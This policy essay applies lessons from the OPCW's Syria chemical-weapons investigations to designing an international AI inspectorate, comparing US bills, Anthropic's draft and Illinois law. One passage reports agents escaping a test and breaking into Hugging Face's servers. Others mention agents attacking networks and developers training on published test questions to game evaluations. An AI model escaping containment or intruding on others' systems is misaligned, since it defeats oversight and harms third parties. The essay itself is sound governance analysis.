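Good rules make it harder for a government to influence what investigators write, but they cannot make it accept the result, as Russia showed when it rejected the OPCW's findings on Douma. The OPCW's record suggests seven safeguards for an AI inspectorate, though some would work less well for AI than they did for chemicals.

The nearest existing examples are national laws and bills under which a government checks companies. The most detailed are two American proposals, neither of which is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) sets out its contents. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic circulated a rival draft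 in Congress and that the draft leaked that October.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Organisations with a licence from the Commerce Department | Organisations that register with the department, without a licence |
| What an evaluator does about an imminent danger | Tells the department within 72 hours | Tells the department within 72 hours |
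| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | A federal court, if the department asks it to |

### Separating the finding from the penalty

The Executive Council was able to restore Syria's rights in July 2026 without revising any finding about the attacks, because investigators had made the findings and governments had chosen the penalty. Having a second body examine the same cases also helped. The Trench, a specialist blog on chemical and biological weapons, describes the JIM as in effect a peer review of the FFM that corrected some findings and validated most. The OPCW lost part of this benefit when it gave attribution to the IIT, which belongs to the same Secretariat as the FFM and starts from its findings.

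Separating fact from attribution would matter less in many AI cases. If inspectors find a forbidden training run in a company's data centre, they already know whose it is. Attribution becomes difficult when AI agents attack a network and nobody knows who runs them, or when a state says it did not know a company was breaking the rules.

Separating fact from political judgement is harder in AI evaluation than in chemical analysis. A chemist can report that a sample contains sarin without deciding whether anyone deserves a penalty. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, defined as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest evaluators could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the precautions meet that standard. In a treaty, evaluators should report whether a model can perform a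 specified task, and governments should decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Under both American proposals, someone other than the evaluator decides whether to block a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, which the Secretary must justify if the developer asks for a hearing. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Judges would therefore have to redo much of the technical work.

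One reasonable argument for involving a court first is that an official who can stop a dangerous model can also stop a harmless one to punish its maker. Hashim thinks that Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. But a court that must weigh all the evidence from scratch may take too long. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position closer to the FRONTIER Act, writing that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training through a well-defined administrative process, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

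### Deciding who may name a culprit before there is a suspect

Russia's vetoes had ended the JIM before the attack on Douma. By the time the OPCW's members voted to replace it, every government knew that letting the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks would mean investigating Syria. This made it easier for Russia to present the IIT as a weapon against its ally.

The members also tried to prepare for cases outside Syria. In a June 2018 decision, they asked the Director-General to propose how independent experts could identify the perpetrators of an attack if the state where it happened requested help, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*. In Ukraine, however, the OPCW has only confirmed what the chemical was, and Ukraine has named the perpetrator itself.

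States find it easier to agree on such a mandate when they don't know whom it will hurt. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so both governments can foresee that they would be the main suspects, and either might refuse to sign. They might accept a narrower mandate that lets inspectors trace an incident to a model and a data centre but leaves governments to decide whether a state was behind it.

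*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the two countries announced a channel for AI incidents that month. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in the first hours after an AI agent escapes, but it carries only what each government chooses to send. If the governments disagree about where an attack came from, they will still need someone to investigate.

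A mandate written in advance can also go out of date, which is a bigger problem for AI than for chemistry. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for not letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, which means only Congress could tighten the rules. A treaty could specify who investigates and how they are appointed, but let a technical committee update the list of forbidden abilities.

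### Access that one state cannot refuse

Syria kept the IIT out for as long as Assad was in power. On paper, the Convention already has a strong remedy for this. Under Article IX, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote against it within 12 hours. No member is known to have ever requested one, so nobody has tested whether a hostile government would let the inspectors in.

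Members can also obstruct an investigation by refusing to fund it. In October 2018 the Council voted on a budget that included money for the new attribution work. McLeish reports that it received 27 votes, one short of the 28 it needed, with five against and eight abstentions. The Conference passed the budget the next month after rejecting three amendments from Russia and Iran. A memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2021), an American think tank that favours more pressure on Russia and Syria, concludes that the two-thirds rule let Russia delay the OPCW's decisions but not stop its work. That is true, but an AI inspectorate would be safer with a multi-year budget.

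Refusing inspectors access would hinder an AI investigation more than a chemical one. The FFM could not enter Khan Shaykhun, but it could take samples from victims who had reached Turkey. A secret training run leaves little evidence outside the building apart from its electricity use, so inspectors who cannot get in may have almost nothing to analyse. No treaty can force a nuclear-armed state to let inspectors in, but a treaty can set out in advance the consequences of refusing.

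Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). This gives any company that wants European customers a good financial reason to cooperate. The threat is much weaker for a military laboratory, or a company that keeps its best model for internal use.

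Amodei wants companies to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety practices and risk controls. This would prevent delays like the FFM's week in Damascus, because the evaluators would already be in the building when a dispute began. But they might become too friendly with the people they were checking, so an inspectorate would need to rotate them.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026) requires evaluators to describe in their report any material limit on their access. Under such a rule, the FFM would have had to list the locked apartments at Location 2 among the limits of its findings.

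### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

The OPCW's laboratories are in rival states, including Russia. The Director-General chooses which of them analyse a sample, and the state under suspicion has no say in the choice.

Under the American proposals, the developer would choose its evaluator. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for evaluators. A conflict of interest remains, because an auditor that wants the same contract next year has to keep the developer happy.

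Licensing is meant to limit lenient evaluations, since a lenient evaluator could lose its licence. Because Anthropic's draft has no licensing scheme, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects auditors to compete by offering the "least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price, as Hashim reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, sees the industry's competitive incentives as an advantage of the bill. Both could be right, because competition improves a service when customers want it to be good, but a developer may not want a thorough audit. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on the evaluators' independence.

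Anthropic has shifted on this point too. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). About six weeks after the leak, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license.

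Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI companies, in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will take place every year from 2028, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. But the auditors will only check whether a company follows its own standards, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company could pass by setting weak ones. The first audit may never happen, because both proposals in Congress would override the Illinois rule. The FRONTIER Act would replace it with its own annual audit.

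None of these measures would put evaluators in rival countries, but a treaty could still copy how the OPCW assigns its work. The inspectorate would keep a list of accredited evaluators from many countries, choose a team for each case, and pay it from a fee on all large developers. Each government could strike a few names from the list in advance, as parties to an arbitration often do, provided some evaluators from outside its own alliance remained. The team would travel to the model, because governments are unlikely to send their leading models to a rival's laboratory.

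### Publishing the method without giving away the test

The OPCW withheld the engineering studies of the Douma cylinders, which let Russia's ambassador suggest that they did not exist. An AI inspectorate would have better reasons for secrecy. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might help somebody build one.

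The inspectorate could still publish most of the method. Before the test, it could deposit a hash of the questions and scoring rules with all the parties, so that nobody could accuse it of changing them afterwards. It could release harmless questions once it had stopped using them, and let a few cleared experts from each side read the dangerous ones in a guarded room.

Publishing the error range would reveal nothing confidential. Suppose a treaty requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a large pool of hazardous tasks. An evaluator draws 200 tasks at random, and the model solves 48 of them, or 24%. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 20%. With 1,000 tasks and the same score, the margin shrinks to about 2.6 points, and the whole range lies above 20%.

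The treaty would have to state in advance whether the score itself or the bottom of its range must exceed the limit. If governments left this open, each would choose the reading that suited it when the first real case arose. The range accounts only for chance variation, so the report would also have to describe the test setup.

The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to report their methods and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the wording before officials see it. But the developer redacts the separate annual audits before publication, though it must explain its redactions. In a treaty, an independent officer should decide what to remove, because if the accused party did it, other governments would assume it had removed whatever was embarrassing.

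### A place for the minority opinion

A formal annex for objections would have spared the OPCW much of the damage from the Douma leaks. The problem for AI is that somebody would object to almost every finding. Specialists disagree about how to test models, many have worked for AI companies or hope to, and a developer facing a penalty could encourage a specialist to dissent. If every report came with a minority opinion, readers would soon stop treating dissent as a warning.

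AI evaluators have an advantage over the OPCW's inspectors because they can often rerun a test. Nobody could recreate the gas at Location 2 to check whether the German toxicologists were right. An evaluator who thinks a model failed only because of a bad setup can suggest a better one, and the team can try it within days. The inspectorate could therefore ask objectors to propose a test that would settle the matter, and publish the result with the objection. It would still need to publish objections that no test can settle, such as a dispute over what a rule means.

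Under the FRONTIER Act, a senior person at the evaluator has to certify that the report "does not omit any material information". If the FFM's leader had been required to sign such a statement, leaving out the toxicologists would have been much riskier. But the requirement leaves one person to judge what is material, and the bill's official summary mentions no right for other team members to record a dissent.

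### Protecting staff and evaluators

It took Whelan about six years to overturn the OPCW's disciplinary decisions, and Bustani's dismissal showed that powerful member states could remove even the Director-General. People who supply evidence about AI face similar risks, and the first serious dispute has already happened at a company.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done.

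The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him it had dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

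Both accounts could be partly true, as in Henderson's case. Outsiders can't judge the OpenAI case because the company has not published its evidence. A treaty could reduce such disputes by listing what employees may tell an evaluator and letting an outside arbiter rule on alleged breaches before anyone loses their job.

Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and give directors a quarterly summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Monthly updates would have been much better than what Whelan experienced. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers. The U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had a section against retaliation, but the summary of the later bill lists none.

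These protections stop at national borders. A treaty body could give its own inspectors access to a fast tribunal, but it could not protect an engineer in a state laboratory whose government regards talking to foreigners as treason. That engineer may know more about a violation than anyone else.

The OPCW hides the names of its laboratories, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires each compliance audit to list the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest. Publishing the names makes sense when the main danger is that a company will influence its auditors with money or jobs. In a dispute between states, an evaluator's own government might threaten them or their family. A treaty body should therefore collect the same information but show it only to an independent reviewer.

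### Whom did the OPCW's procedures persuade?

Sceptics can argue that careful procedure is mostly wasted effort, since these safeguards did not persuade Russia to accept the OPCW's findings. When the OPCW answered an objection to the evidence, Russia raised another, or said that the investigators had no right to be there. They can also argue that a government that has decided to reject a finding will always find a flaw in it, and that every safeguard that slows an investigation gives that government more time.

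The best reply is that procedure is meant for undecided states. The OPCW's voting record offers some evidence of whether it persuaded them, and McLeish gives the figures for 2018.

| Vote in the Conference | For the investigation or penalty | On Russia's side | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: allow the OPCW to name perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 26 |
| November 2018: reject a Russian and Chinese plan for a working group to review how this would happen | 82 | 30 | 31 |
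| November 2018: pass the 2019 budget, including this work | 99 | 27 | 18 |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 |

Between June 2018 and April 2021, opposition fell by nine votes, while support rose by only five and abstentions by eight. Overall, governments were more willing to stop opposing the investigators than to support them. The drop in opposition still made it much easier to win two thirds of the votes cast. That majority requires twice as many votes in favour as against, so each opponent who abstains reduces the number needed by two. Supporters had 34 more votes than they needed in June 2018 and 57 more in April 2021.

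South Africa had voted against the mandate in June 2018. Before the 2021 vote, Daily Maverick (2021) reported that the South African government felt unable to oppose the suspension because doing so might seem to condone Syria's failure to cooperate and even the use of chemical weapons. The government also thought that the OPCW had not tried every way of engaging Syria, so abstaining was the obvious compromise. Syria's refusal to cooperate seems to have mattered more to South Africa than the details of the chemistry. If so, a clear request with a deadline can persuade a government that does not want to judge the science.

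India partly softened its opposition sooner. It voted against the mandate in June 2018 and supported the Russian and Chinese plan that November, but abstained on the budget despite its objections to the new mandate and the lack of consensus, according to the Embassy of India's *India’s two Explanations of Vote in the 23rd session* (2018).

These votes are weak evidence for the quality of the OPCW's work. They were about different questions, and many governments vote with their allies whatever a report says. Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2023), a later memo by the same think tank, found that Western governments were winning over states that had opposed them or abstained. It attributes this partly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and veiled threats to use chemical weapons, which have nothing to do with how the OPCW handles samples. Ballots are also open, so small states know larger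 ones can see how they vote. Syria said its opponents had used threats and intimidation to pass the 2018 decision.

Majority votes also have a drawback. According to the United Nations, Russia told the Security Council in 2021 that the suspension had broken with the practice of consensus and damaged the OPCW's credibility, an objection it could make without discussing whether Syria had used sarin.

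The case for procedure as a way to preserve evidence is stronger. The IIT could measure the Kafr Zeita cylinder because the OPCW had kept it. The 2018 decision allows the OPCW to share what it has with UN investigators. Amnesty International welcomed the decision in *OPCW resolution a crucial step towards identifying those behind chemical weapons violations* because national and international courts could then use the evidence. When Assad's government fell, his successors opened archives that investigators could compare with records the OPCW had made years before. Nobody could have planned for that in 2018, but the comparison would be worth little if the OPCW had kept poor records.

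An AI inspectorate could preserve its evidence more easily than the OPCW can. The FRONTIER Act would make developers keep full audit reports for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterwards. Preserved evidence can help punish a violation, but evidence that convinces people eight years later is less useful for AI, because a dangerous model could do its damage within weeks. An inspectorate would therefore also need the power to pause a model on a provisional finding for a fixed period, such as the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

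The argument about undecided states may also apply poorly to an AI treaty. Most OPCW members were neither accusing Syria nor defending it. If only the United States and China signed an AI agreement, there would be no undecided majority to persuade. Each government would judge findings about itself, and even an excellent procedure might change nothing. An agreement that also included the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would have members who could be persuaded and who could respond to a violation, for example by withholding the hardware for the next model.
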